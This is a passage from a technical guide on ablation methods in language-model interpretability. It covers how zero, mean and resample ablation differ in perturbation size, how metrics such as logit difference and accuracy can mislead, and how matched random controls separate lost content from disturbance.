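Larger perturbations tend to do more damage, much as larger doses do, so it helps to know how far each method moves the activation. Let $a$ be the activation on a random input, $m$ its mean, and $V = \mathbb{E}\lVert a - m\rVert^2$ its total variance. For any constant $c$,

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert c - a\rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\lVert (c - m) - (a - m)\rVert^2 = \lVert c - m\rVert^2 + V$$

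The cross term disappears because $a - m$ averages to zero. Setting $c = m$ gives $V$ for mean ablation, and setting $c = 0$ gives $V + \lVert m\rVert^2$ for zero ablation. For resampling, let $a'$ be the activation on an independent input. The cross term disappears again, this time because the two inputs are unrelated:

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert a' - a\rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\lVert a' - m\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\lVert a - m\rVert^2 = 2V$$

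A counterfactual input depends on the original. If the two activations have the same mean, the same variance $V$, and correlation $\rho$, their expected squared difference is $2V(1-\rho)$, which is small when the edit changes little of what the component computes.

Suppose the constant part of the activation is large compared with its variation, with $\lVert m\rVert^2 = 9V$:

| Method | Expected squared size | Length relative to mean ablation |
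| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | $V$ | 1 |
| Resample | $2V$ | 1.41 |
| Zero | $V + 9V = 10V$ | 3.16 |
| Counterfactual, $\rho = 0.8$ | $0.4V$ | 0.63 |

Zero ablation moves this activation about 3.2 times as far as mean ablation does, although both remove the same information about the input. For the optimal constant, the first formula gives $V + \lVert a^* - m\rVert^2$, which is never less than $V$. So optimal ablation moves the activation at least as far as mean ablation and still does less damage. The damage depends on the direction of the move as well as its size, which is why size-matched controls are useful.

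A nonzero mean activation can make two families look different under zero ablation even when they use information in the same way. Imagine two families in which every layer has the same variance $V$ and damage is proportional to the length of the perturbation, with a length of $\sqrt{V}$ lowering the metric by 0.2. In family A, the activations average zero at every layer. Family B is identical except at layer 3, where the mean $m$ satisfies $\lVert m\rVert^2 = 9V$. Mean ablation produces a flat damage profile at 0.2 for both families. Zero ablation produces the same flat profile for family A but a peak of 0.63 at layer 3 for family B. The extra damage comes entirely from removing a constant, but a reader could take the peak as evidence that B concentrates the function in layer 3.

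That constant may still be important to the model, since later layers were trained with it present, but it acts as a fixed bias and carries no information about the prompt. Researchers can find out how much it matters by calculating $\lVert m\rVert^2 / V$ for each component, using only the activations they already collect for the means. If the ratio differs between families at the layers where the zero-ablation profiles differ, the constant is a likely explanation.

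OLMo 2 normalises each attention output, giving it a squared length of $d$, the number of channels, if the learned gains all equal 1. Zero ablation then makes an equally large change at every layer, with an average squared size of $V + \lVert m\rVert^2 = d$. In Llama, which has no such norm, the size of the change depends on the size of each layer's attention output.

Mean ablation has a trap of its own in such models. If the researcher inserts the mean before the output norm, the norm stretches it back to full length. Suppose the mean of the normalised outputs has a squared length of $0.1d$, and the outputs all have about the same length before the norm. Inserting the mean after the norm gives an expected squared perturbation of $0.9d$. Inserting it before gives

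$$d + d - 2\sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{0.1d} \approx 1.37d$$

which is larger than the $d$ of zero ablation. A hook in the same nominal place in Llama would insert the mean unchanged. For a whole attention output in OLMo 2, the mean should therefore go in after the norm.

### Where the methods disagree and where they agree

A forum post about one layer of Gemma 2 2B reports an extreme disagreement between zero ablation and mean ablation. The experiment was a search for the attention head that drives a feature responding to repeated words. The feature came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few "features" out of thousands. Zeroing one head cut the feature's activation by 57%, which suggested that this head drives it. Replacing the same head's output with its mean raised the feature's activation by 7%, and no head in the layer changed it by more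 than about 14% under mean ablation.

One explanation is that the feature depends on the head's constant output and hardly at all on what the head computes about the prompt. Gemma 2's output norm would also rescale the remaining heads differently under the two replacements, which may account for part of the gap. The two methods agreed on a second feature in the layer, which fell by about 30% under both when another head was ablated. The post covers one layer of one model and measures a feature's activation, not performance on a task.

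The choice of replacement can also make a model's processing look more or less distributed across layers. Li and Janson show this with causal tracing, which restores activations instead of removing them. The researcher first corrupts the subject of a factual prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", usually by adding random noise to the subject's tokens. The researcher then restores the intact activations of a few layers and measures how much of the right answer's lost probability returns. In GPT-2 XL, with noise, the best window of five attention layers at the last token recovered 20.2%, while windows centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered 7.0% on average. With an optimal constant in place of the noise, the figures were 42.6% and 1.7%. The best window therefore recovered about 3 times the middle-layer average with noise and 25 times with the constant.

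Other results are less sensitive to the choice of replacement. Kousar and Zia ran both mean and resample ablation on the 12 blocks of the smallest MambaVision model, and the two methods ranked the blocks almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96. Resampling did significantly more damage in seven blocks and significantly less in none, as expected, since its perturbation is about $\sqrt{2}$ times as long.

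In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. For each task, they found the heads and MLPs that recur across examples, then zeroed them. Removing a task's own set hurt performance on that task only slightly more than removing another task's set, by 0.7 percentage points on average with one way of selecting components and 5.4 with another. They repeated the experiments with mean ablation and reached the same conclusions.

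The other study, *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026), covers six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. It selects the 0.1% of MLP neurons that matter most for one task and replaces their activations with values from an altered version of the problem (counterfactual ablation). Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% on other tasks from the same domain, such as formal reasoning, and by 2.5% on tasks from different domains. Han and colleagues report similar results with mean and zero ablation.

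These findings are reassuring for comparisons between tasks, but a layer profile is more sensitive to the ablation method. Han and colleagues ablate one set of neurons and compare the effects on different tasks, so a large mean activation in those neurons would tend to increase the damage on all of them. Much the same is true of Li and Subramani's component sets, which overlap heavily between tasks. Each point in a layer profile comes from a different component with its own mean, so the effects of those means don't cancel when points are compared. Showing that a profile is robust therefore requires comparing the whole profile under each method, not just the headline conclusion.

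### Which inputs the mean comes from

The mean is taken over a set of inputs, called the reference set, and the choice of set changes what the ablation removes. Suppose a head signals that the next word will be a name. The next word is a name in every prompt of the Anna and Paul task, so the signal is part of the head's mean over those prompts, and mean ablation leaves it in place. A mean over ordinary web text would contain little of the signal, so the ablation would remove it along with the identity of the name. Either reference set can be sensible, but using one for Pythia and the other for OLMo would confound the comparison.

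The size of the set usually matters less. The mean of $n$ independent inputs misses the true mean by an expected squared distance of $V/n$, so by the formula for constants the perturbation on a new input has an expected squared size of $V(1 + 1/n)$. With 256 inputs, that is 0.4% more than with the true mean. Kousar and Zia used the first 256 of their 50,000 evaluation images as the reference set. Because these images helped determine their own replacement value, Kousar and Zia also scored the effects on 48,000 images that no reference set had used. No effect changed by more than 0.024 percentage points.

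A mismatched reference set did much more harm. Kousar and Zia calculated their means on images 224 pixels wide, then tested the model on images 384 pixels wide. They measured the content effect, which is the damage from the real ablation beyond that from an equally large perturbation at the same place. With means recalculated at 384 pixels, the effect was 0.23 percentage points (95% interval 0.13 to 0.33). With the 224-pixel means, it was −0.005 points (95% interval −0.10 to 0.09).

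The formula for constants suggests why. If $c$ is an outdated mean and $m$ the current one, the ablation adds $\lVert c - m\rVert^2$ to the squared size of the perturbation. This addition is unrelated to what the block computed for the image, and the matched perturbation includes an equally large one, so the ablation and the matched perturbation become harder to tell apart. The model was not trained at 384 pixels, which may have made the mismatch unusually severe. Something similar could happen in language models if a researcher computes means on plain text and ablates on chat-formatted prompts, particularly if only one of the families was trained on that format.

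Mean ablation in a language model also requires choosing which token positions to average over. Li and Janson calculate a separate mean for each position from 20,000 prompts, because an activation at the third token may differ a lot from one at the fifteenth. If the prompts vary in length and only one reaches the last position, the mean there is that prompt's own activation, so mean ablation changes nothing there. They solve this by pooling all positions at or beyond the length of the shortest prompt. The problem can be worse in one model family than in another, because different tokenizers split the same prompts into different numbers of tokens.

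Tokenizers can also misalign activations in counterfactual and resample ablation. Li and Janson give the pair "Paris is a city in" and "Paris is not a city in", where the extra word shifts everything after it by one position. The ablation then inserts the activation for "a" at the position of "city". A swapped name that takes one token in Llama and two in Pythia would create the same misalignment in Pythia alone.

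### The first token

Language models often direct much of their attention to the first token, even when it means nothing. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, a 2024 workshop paper by Gu, Pang and colleagues, found this "attention sink" in models as small as Pythia 14M and on sequences of random tokens. It appears even when the first token is an ordinary word instead of a special start token. The paper describes the sink as a store for surplus attention, because the softmax forces a head's attention weights to add up to 1 even when the head has nothing to look up. When Gu and colleagues trained models of up to 1 billion parameters with a form of attention that lacks this constraint, no sink appeared.

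The first token also tends to have very large activations. In Llama 2, for example, early MLPs create them. Zeroing such an MLP at every token would probably disrupt the sink in all later layers. The profile would then peak at the layer that creates the large activation, regardless of the task, and that layer varies between families.

A start token's activations are the same for every prompt because later tokens cannot influence them, so $V = 0$. Mean ablation and resampling therefore change nothing there. Zero ablation removes no information about the prompt, but it changes the activation by its full length, which may be very large. Li and Janson add a constant token to the start of every prompt and do not ablate its activations, because they regard it as part of the architecture.

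The tokenizer of Llama 3.1 8B adds a start token automatically, while other tokenizers add one only if the researcher asks for it. Code that skips position 0 would then exempt the start token from ablation in one family and the first word of the prompt in the other. One solution is to put the same token at the start of every prompt in both families and exclude it from the ablation. If one family never saw a start token in training, a common word would probably do, since attention sinks also form on ordinary words.

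The first token's large activation can distort the mean used for ablation even if the ablation skips that token. Suppose the first token's activation has 310 times the norm of a typical one, and the researcher averages over all tokens of 20-token prompts. The first token then contributes a vector with about $310/20 = 15.5$ times the typical norm to the mean, and mean ablation writes that mean at every other position.

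Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, report spikes of this size, one of 310 times at layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B and one of 11 times at layer 7 of Gemma 3 12B. Their study measures how similar the residual stream remains from layer to layer, not damage from ablation, but it shows how far the first token can distort a comparison between families. They averaged activations over all tokens of 10,000 passages in 16 models, calculated one similarity score per model, and compared it with the value expected if each layer wrote something unrelated to what the others wrote. In 15 models, the layers were 20% to 44% more alike than this reference, while in Gemma 3 12B they were about 18% less alike.

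Gahtan and colleagues then repeated the calculation with controls that used only the token at position 1, scaled every token to the same length before averaging, or removed the one or three directions in which the passages differed most. Each control moved Gemma from below the reference to between 27% and 42% above it, in line with the other families. Excluding the start token also raised Llama from 24% to 41%. The apparent difference between Gemma and every other family was thus largely an effect of very large activations. However, using a single position shifted some Qwen3.5 results substantially, so Gahtan and colleagues treat the controls as sensitivity checks and keep the original average as their main measurement.

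### The remaining tokens

Ablating a component at every later token measures everything it does for the prompt, whereas ablating it only at the last token measures what it writes at the point of prediction and leaves its earlier outputs intact. Suppose a head detects, at the second "Anna", that the name has occurred before. Removing the head everywhere could make the model answer incorrectly, but removing it only at the last token would do almost nothing, because other heads can still read the result from the earlier position.

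The choice of tokens can also affect the depth of a peak. In the causal-tracing experiment with GPT-2 XL, restoring attention layers at the last token worked best for layers 30 to 34. When Li and Janson restored attention at the subject tokens, using windows of nine layers, recovery was strongest for layers 0 to 5 and 25 to 30. If one study ablates at the last token and another at all tokens, their profiles can peak at different depths even when both use the same model.

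Within a single study, the same position rule can pick out different words in different model families. Ablating at token 9 may hit the second "Anna" in one family and the word before it in another, because the two tokenizers split the earlier words differently. Researchers can avoid this by defining each position by the text it covers, such as the last token of the second "Anna", and looking up the index separately for every prompt and model.

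## Choosing a metric that can register the damage

Once the ablation acts on the right component and the right words in every model, the researcher has to reduce each model's output to a number. A poor metric can miss real damage in one family but detect it in another.

### Five metrics

For one prompt, let $z_v$ be the logit of vocabulary item $v$, $r$ the right answer and $w$ a chosen wrong one. Let $p$ be the intact model's probabilities and $q$ the ablated model's.

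| Metric | Definition | What it misses | If all logits are multiplied by $k > 0$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | Share of prompts on which $z_r$ is the highest logit | Any change that leaves the top answer as it was | Unchanged |
| Rank | Number of tokens with a higher logit than $r$ | How far apart the logits are | Unchanged |
| Log-probability | $z_r - \log\sum_v e^{z_v}$ | Changes in confidence when the probability is close to 1 | Changes, but not in proportion |
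| Logit difference | $z_r - z_w$ | Every token except these two | Multiplied by $k$ |
| KL divergence | $\sum_v p_v \log (p_v/q_v)$ | Whether the change helps or hurts | Changes, but not in proportion |

Adding the same constant to every logit changes none of the five metrics, but it does change the raw logit of the right answer, so that logit is a poor metric on its own.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, advise computing several metrics and trusting logit difference most where they disagree. Each component adds a vector to the residual stream, so apart from the final normalisation it also adds a certain amount to the logit difference. Its effect on probability depends on everything else in the model, so adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. Their GPT-2 medium example restores activations layer by layer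 on a prompt about the Eiffel Tower. The rank of the right answer jumps around layer 15 and its probability around layer 17, so the choice of metric changes which layer looks decisive.

Logit difference can also be hard to interpret, because it falls if the right answer's logit drops, if the wrong answer's logit rises, or if the ablation damages the model so badly that all tokens get similar logits. Recording the log-probability of each name separately helps to distinguish these cases. If the ablation has removed only the information about who gave the ticket, "Anna" becomes more likely as "Paul" becomes less likely, whereas broader damage usually makes both names unlikely.

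### Floors and ceilings

On Huang's two tasks, GPT-2 small answered 0.0% of 200 arithmetic questions and 99.5% of 200 copying prompts correctly. Its average log-probability for the right answer was −7.44 on arithmetic and −0.83 on copying, so log-probability could fall further on both. A log-probability of −0.83 corresponds to a probability of only about 0.44, which is enough to rank first because many other words share the rest. Ablating one of the five strongest heads lowered the log-probability by an average of 0.412, which multiplies the probability by about 0.66. The right word can easily still rank first after a loss of that size, in which case accuracy would not change.

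A floor can also make heads look more specialised than they are. The five copying heads have no effect on arithmetic accuracy, but their effect on arithmetic log-probability was about 0.27, which is 0.139 less than their effect on copying and about two thirds as large. This effect is hard to interpret because GPT-2 small cannot do these sums, so the heads are not supporting a working method of addition. They may only raise the probability the model gives to numbers in general.

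Ceilings hide heads that hurt performance, since ablating one can improve a model at 99.5% by at most half a percentage point. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the equivalent problem at a floor. They ran GPT-2 small on altered name-completion prompts, restored one head's original activation at a time, and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. When they measured probability, they missed a head that works against the right name. That name's probability was only 0.03 in the altered run, so restoring the head could lower it by at most 0.03. It fell by 0.022, less than the 0.027 needed for detection. They did detect the head using logit difference, which has no such lower limit.

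On the same task, one model can score near the floor or ceiling while another does not. DistilGPT2 scored 90.0% on Huang's copying task, so accuracy would probably be more sensitive to small losses in it than in GPT-2 small. Before ablating anything, researchers can adjust the task's difficulty until every intact model scores well away from the floor and ceiling.

### Equal damage from different starting points

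Suppose an ablation lowers the logit difference by 2 in two families. Family A starts at +1 and falls to −1, while family B starts at +5 and falls to +3. If the two names are the only plausible answers, a logit difference of $d$ gives the right name a probability of $1/(1+e^{-d})$, and the metrics give these effects:

| Metric | Effect in family A | Effect in family B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logit difference | 2.00 | 2.00 |
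| Top answer | Right to wrong | Still right |
| Probability | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| Log-probability | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| KL divergence | 0.46 | 0.03 |

Accuracy would show a different effect in each family even though the ablation lowered the logit difference by the same amount in both. A graded metric does not necessarily solve this, since the effect on log-probability is about 24 times as large in A as in B. Variation among real prompts makes the difference in accuracy loss smaller but does not remove it. If the logit differences in each family follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2, the same drop lowers accuracy from 69% to 31% in A and from 99% to 93% in B.

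Xu found a case like family B in OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts relative of OLMo. On prompts like the one about Anna and Paul, Xu ablated five heads that attend strongly to the repeated name. In other models, heads of this kind suppress that name so that the model predicts the other one. The average logit difference fell from 3.95 to 0.95, but top-1 accuracy, the share of prompts on which the right name scores higher than every other token in the vocabulary, rose by 0.6 percentage points.

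The results differ partly because the two metrics compare the right name with different tokens. Before the ablation, OLMoE ranked the right name above the wrong one on 99.6% of prompts, but its top-1 accuracy was only 58.6%. When the right name didn't come first, a third token, such as a function word, usually did. If the five heads mainly lower the wrong name's logit, ablating them shrinks the logit difference but hardly affects whether the right name ranks above those other tokens. Xu compared the accuracy result with the effect of ablating random heads from the same layers, but gives no such comparison for logit difference in this case. Ablating any five heads in those layers may therefore have caused some of the fall of 3.0.

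OLMo shows a similar pattern on prompts that call for a year later than a given one. OLMo and Pythia both started at 99.6% accuracy. Ablating the five heads that attend most selectively to the given year's last two digits lowered accuracy by 68.6 points in Pythia and 0.6 points in OLMo. But OLMo's logit difference fell by 1.98 from about 5.0, so its small loss of accuracy doesn't show that it hardly uses such heads.

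### Why raw effects differ between families

Model families can differ in logit scale as well as in starting point. Doubling every logit in a model doubles all its logit-difference effects without changing any of its top answers. It also makes the model more confident, because a logit difference of $d$ makes the right answer $e^d$ times as likely as the wrong one. But confidence has no bearing on how a function is distributed over layers, and a family can have a higher profile just because it is more confident.

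Gemma 2 also applies soft-capping, a step that keeps its final logits between −30 and 30:

$$z' = 30\tanh(z/30)$$

After Gemma 2's logit cap, raw logits of 2 and 0 still differ by 2.00, but raw logits of 30 and 28 differ by only 0.88. A head that raises both names' logits equally therefore changes the logit difference in Gemma 2 but not in Llama, which has no cap. Calculating the logit difference before the cap avoids this. Log-probability still has to use the capped logits, because they determine what the model predicts.

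**Vocabulary size** affects log-probability and rank. If a model gives every token the same probability, each token's log-probability is −10.8 with GPT-2's 50,257 tokens and −12.5 with Gemma 2's 256,000. An uninformative prediction therefore scores lower in Gemma 2, although the logit difference is zero in both models.

**Answers of several tokens** have no single logit. Huang adds up the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens, each conditional on the ones before it:

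$$\log P(\text{answer}) = \sum_t \log P(a_t \mid \text{prompt}, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

The difference between two such sums extends the logit difference to answers of any length, because for single tokens the difference in log-probability equals the difference in logits. Averaging over the tokens can make two families look different when they aren't. The second half of a name is usually easy to guess from the first, so an ablation might lower the first token's log-probability by 1.0 and leave the second's unchanged. The average effect is then 0.5 in a family that splits the name into two tokens, but 1.0 in a family that stores it as one. Xu avoided the problem by using only words that are single tokens in all three models' tokenizers, which meant leaving out years in the 1900s.

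### Absolute, percentage and standardised effects

An absolute effect, such as a drop of 2.0 in logit difference, is easy to interpret within one model, but it also reflects any difference in logit scale between families. If B's logits are all twice A's, B's effects are twice as large even when each ablation removes the same share of the logit difference in both.

Dividing each effect by the intact model's score removes that factor. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) uses the effect as a percentage of the original logit difference as its main measure, rather than the share of predictions that change. Percentages can be misleading when the intact score is small. A drop of 2 is 40% of an intact score of +5 but 200% of an intact score of +1.

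Percentages of accuracy also need a correction for guessing. Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, score a layer as

$$1 - \frac{\max(\text{acc}_{\text{ablated}} - c,\, 0)}{\max(\text{acc}_{\text{intact}} - c,\, 0)}$$

where $c$ is the accuracy of random guessing. On questions with four options, $c$ is 25%. A fall of 3 percentage points then counts as 5% for a model that starts at 85%, but 60% for one that starts at 30%. With 200 questions, a fall of 3 points could easily be noise, so the weaker model's profile could show large peaks that mean nothing. Hinostroza and colleagues warn against using the score at all when the intact model does worse than chance.

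Two percentages can also have different denominators. Zhang and Nanda divide by the distance between the logit difference on the original prompt and on the altered one. If swapping the names changes the logit difference from +4 to −4, that distance is 8. An ablation that lowers the logit difference from +4 to 0 does 50% damage by this convention, but 100% as a share of the intact score.

A standardised effect is an effect divided by a standard deviation, often the one across components, as in Zhang and Nanda's rule for detecting heads. This helps pick out unusual components within one model, but it can erase the difference under study when models are compared. In the six-layer example from the first section, the peak of model A is 2.3 above that model's mean effect, and the highest point of the flat model B is 0.13 above its own mean. In standard deviations, these gaps become 2.2 and 1.8,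 so a nearly flat profile looks almost as peaked as a sharp one. Standardising by the variation across prompts instead makes a trivial effect look large in a model that responds to every prompt in nearly the same way.

Publishing the intact scores alongside the absolute effects lets readers work out the percentages themselves. A difference between families is more convincing if it appears in both the absolute and the percentage effects.

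### How far layer rankings depend on the metric

A change of metric can alter the shape of a profile as well as its height. Zhang and Nanda restored MLP activations in GPT-2 XL on factual prompts and compared the effect at the subject's last token with the effect at its middle tokens. The total effect at the last token was 4.33 times that at the middle tokens when they measured probability, but only 1.22 times when they measured logit difference. The probability result is much stronger evidence than the logit difference result that the model recalls the fact mainly at one token.

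In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed layers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B and tested both on MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exam questions. When they scored the models by which answer was most likely, only removing layers near the start of the network did serious damage. When the models had to write out an answer, removing middle and deep layers also caused large drops. Scoring Llama the first way and Qwen the second would make Llama seem to rely mainly on its early layers and Qwen on layers throughout the network.

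Song and colleagues conclude that multi-step reasoning needs the full depth of the network, but the accumulation of errors over a long answer could also explain their result. If an ablation adds a 1% chance of a fatal mistake at each token, only about 37% of 100-token answers avoid one. Small damage at any layer could then cause a large loss of accuracy, even if that layer does no reasoning. Both scoring methods produce accuracies, so the contrast comes from what the model has to do rather than from the scale of measurement.

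Some studies do not measure damage at all. They compare the residual stream before and after each layer, $x$ and $y$, and take one minus the cosine similarity as the layer's importance:

$$1 - \frac{x \cdot y}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert}$$

This is much faster than removing layers one by one, but it assumes that a layer that barely turns the vector has little effect on the answer. Hinostroza and colleagues prove that this assumption can fail completely. In a simplified version of their construction, the residual stream has three numbers, and the model outputs "0" if the first is larger than the second and "1" otherwise.

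| Step | Vector afterwards | Importance by cosine similarity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | (0, 1, 0) | |
| Layer 1 adds 100 to the third number | (0, 1, 100) | 0.99 |
| Layer 2 adds 1 to the first number | (1, 1, 100) | 0.00005 |
| Layer 3 adds 100 times the first number to itself and subtracts 100 from the third | (101, 1, 0) | 0.99 |

The intact model correctly answers "0". Removing layer 2, which has almost no importance by cosine similarity, leaves the first number at zero, so layer 3 has nothing to amplify and the model answers "1".

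Something similar happens in trained models. Layer 16 of OLMo barely changes the vector's direction, yet removing the layer lowered accuracy by an average of 66% over ten datasets. Hinostroza and colleagues compared the cosine score with the measured change in accuracy for 28 middle layers in each of three models. The correlation was −0.46 in Pythia, −0.23 in Mistral and −0.15 in OLMo. A correlation of −1 would mean that higher scores perfectly predicted larger losses. The score therefore predicts accuracy loss poorly, and more poorly in some families than in others, which makes it particularly unsuitable for comparing families.

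Cosine similarity can also make profiles look alike. Cosine scores had led He and colleagues to conclude that a layer's importance hardly depends on the task. The score doesn't measure whether the model answers correctly, so it cannot separate tasks that use the same large movements of the residual stream for different purposes. Hinostroza and colleagues measured accuracy instead and found that removing layer 14 of OLMo lowered it by about 41% on a mathematics dataset and about 1% on a programming dataset. Accuracy is a sensible reference for choosing layers to prune, but it still has the floors and ceilings described above and could miss layers that affect only confidence.

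The best layers to remove also depend on what the pruned model should preserve. *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers*, a 2026 preprint, compares two scores for choosing layers to remove from Llama 2 7B. A score based on how errors propagate favours removing middle layers, while Block Influence, a score from earlier pruning work, favours removing deep ones. Removing four layers gave a perplexity of 7.9 with the error-based score and 8.5 with Block Influence, where lower is better. The preprint nevertheless suggests that removing deep layers better preserves the features needed for particular tasks.

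Rankings do not always change with the metric. *Weight Patching* (2026) measured the importance of heads and MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B on an instruction-following task, once by KL divergence and once by similarity to an internal reference vector. The two maps looked nearly identical. This result covers one task in one model, and both metrics are continuous, so neither has the thresholds that make accuracy jump. Researchers can run the same check in every family with little extra computation, because they can calculate all five metrics in the first table from a single set of saved logits.

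## Separating lost content from disturbance with matched controls

Ablating a component removes the information in its output and also shifts the residual stream away from its usual value. Later layers might respond badly to any shift of that size at that depth, so a large ablation effect, even on a good metric, does not show what the component computed. In the six-layer example from the first section, model A lost 3.0 at layer 3. If adding a meaningless vector of the same length at layer 3 caused a loss of 2.8, the peak would mainly show that the model is sensitive to disturbance there.

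The same problem can make a function concentrated in one layer look evenly spread. Ablating any layer of Model B caused a drop of about 0.7. Suppose a meaningless disturbance causes a drop of 0.6 at every layer except layer 3, where it causes a drop of only 0.1. Most of the damage at layer 3 would then come from losing what the layer computed, while most of the damage at other layers would come from the disturbance itself.

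### What each control holds fixed

Matched controls help to separate the two effects. The table lists them from the loosest to the strictest.

| Control | What it holds fixed | What it leaves free |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random components | Number of components | Depth, size and direction of the change |
| Random components from the same layers | Number and depth | Size and direction of the change |
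| Components with a similar activation or weight norm | Number, depth and one influence on size | The other influences on size, and direction |
| The ablation's own change with its channels shuffled | Exact place, and size at every token | Which channels carry the change |
| The ablation's own change with random signs flipped | Exact place, and size in every channel | Whether each channel goes up or down |

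Controls that ablate other components show whether a head is unusual among heads. Controls that shuffle the ablation's change to the activations, or flip its sign, show whether the ablation does more harm than an arbitrary change at the same place. A profile over whole layers needs the second kind of control, because there is no other layer at the same depth to compare with.

### Random heads and held-out prompts

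Huang measured the five top-ranked heads on held-out prompts. This is necessary because the heads with the largest measured effects tend to be ones whose measurements noise inflated. Suppose none of GPT-2 small's 144 heads had any effect and every measurement were noise with the same standard error. The top five would still average about 2.2 standard errors above zero on the prompts used to choose them, and about zero on new prompts. The bias grows with the number of heads, so in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024, the top five would average about 2.9 standard errors above zero. Without held-out prompts, the larger model could seem to have stronger specialised heads just because it has more heads to choose from.

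For the random control, Huang drew five heads from all 144, averaged their effects, and repeated this 1,000 times. Each draw for the layer-matched control took the same number of heads from each layer as the chosen set, which had three in the first layer, one in the second and one in the last. These draws excluded the chosen heads so that they could not serve as their own controls. Because Huang averaged the effects of removing heads one at a time, both controls could reuse stored results without further runs of the model.

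| Heads | Average effect on held-out prompts (nats) | Range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chosen on the discovery prompts | 0.412 | 0.353 to 0.474 (95% confidence interval) |
| Random | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 (middle 90% of draws) |
| Random, same layers | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 (middle 90% of draws) |

A nat is the unit of log-probability with natural logarithms. If $k$ of $B$ control draws do at least as well as the chosen heads, the p-value is

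$$p = \frac{k+1}{B+1}$$

None of the 1,000 draws reached 0.412 under either control, so $p$ is about 0.001, the smallest value that 1,000 draws can give. The heads matter far more on this task than their depth alone would explain.

That result does not show that the heads are specialised for copying, so Huang tested this by subtracting each set's effect on arithmetic prompts from its effect on copying prompts. The difference was 0.139 nats for the chosen heads and 0.011 on average for random ones, but random sets varied so much that $p$ was 0.078. In a single larger rerun with 500 examples, which Huang had committed to in advance, the difference fell to 0.056 nats and $p$ rose to 0.274, although the chosen heads still affected copying more than both sets of controls did. In DistilGPT2, the test for specialisation gave $p = 0.001$. The evidence therefore supports specialised copying heads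 in the smaller model but not in GPT-2 small, even though the two belong to the same family.

Huang's controls match the number and depth of the ablated heads but not the size of the disturbance. All the ablations set heads to zero, and ranking heads by the resulting damage tends to favour those with a larger constant output than random heads usually have. Some of the gap between 0.412 and 0.051 could therefore come from larger disturbances, and Huang did not repeat the experiment with mean ablation.

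### Random sets with a long tail

A few random sets may happen to include a component essential to the model. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, found this in OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for code. For each of 16 elements of Python, such as the `try` statement, Wilam zeroed the 5% of MLP neurons that responded most strongly to it, then measured the model's loss (its negative log-probability for the correct token) where Python's grammar fixes the next token. At the end of pretraining, zeroing these neurons raised the loss by a median of 0.40 nats more than zeroing an average random set of the same size. The increase was above the random average for 14 of the 16 elements.

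Wilam did not divide these differences by the standard deviation of the random sets, because that standard deviation kept growing as the number of draws increased. Suppose ablating 99% of random sets raises the loss by about 0.10 nats, give or take 0.02, and ablating the other 1%, which contain a vital neuron, raises it by 5. A sample of 20 sets has an 82% chance of missing the vital neuron, in which case an effect of 0.4 looks 15 standard deviations above the mean. With enough draws to include the vital neuron at its true rate, the standard deviation is about 0.49, and the same effect is half a standard deviation above the mean. Standardising effects this way could make two families look different because of one unlucky draw.

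Counting how many random sets do as much damage avoids this problem, since 0.4 is more damage than 99% of the sets do in both cases. At the end of pretraining, the neurons of eight of Wilam's 16 elements did more damage than any of the 320 random sets. That is barely enough sets, because a standard correction for 16 tests requires the smallest p-value to be at most $0.05/16 = 0.00313$, and the smallest that 320 sets can give is $1/321 = 0.00312$. With 200 sets, no element could have passed, however much damage its neurons did.

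### Matching on norm

*Borrowed Geometry* (Bektursun, 2026) shows how much a result can depend on the choice of control. Bektursun connected one frozen layer of Gemma 4 31B, layer 26, to a small trained interface and used the combination to control a simulated robot in a task with cubes. Bektursun had singled out head 28 because it attends strongly to matching words in English text and matters for copying strings of bits. Zeroing it lowered the success rate from 63.3% to 10.0% over 30 attempts.

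| Control heads in layer 26 | Average drop (points) | Head 28's drop as a multiple |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One head with little attention to matching words | 16.7 | 3.2 |
| Three heads with the closest activation norm | 18.9 | 2.8 |
| Three heads with the closest output-projection norm | 45.6 | 1.2 |

The size of a head's contribution to the residual stream depends on its output weights as well as its activation, so a head with ordinary activations can still make a large contribution if its output weights are large. Matching only on activation norm does not control for differences in output weights.

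The last row doesn't establish that weight norm explains the effect, because two of its three heads happen to be among the only three in the layer that did more damage than head 28. Across all 32 heads, weight norm was a poor predictor of damage once Bektursun accounted for the other measured properties ($p = 0.75$). With three control heads and 30 attempts, the ratio depends heavily on which heads happen to be closest. In the full sweep of the layer, which is more informative, the average drop was 25.9 points and head 28 ranked fourth of 32. Bektursun also retrained the system with five random seeds and compared head 28 with the single control head each time. The ratio averaged 1.82, and the original 3.2 was the highest of the five.

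Matching on norm can also remove part of a real effect. Training may have given a head large output weights because the model relies on it, so its norm may partly reflect its importance. If ablating a head does no more damage than ablating others with the same norm, the head could still matter a great deal, but the damage is not evidence that its content is special.

### Size-matched perturbations

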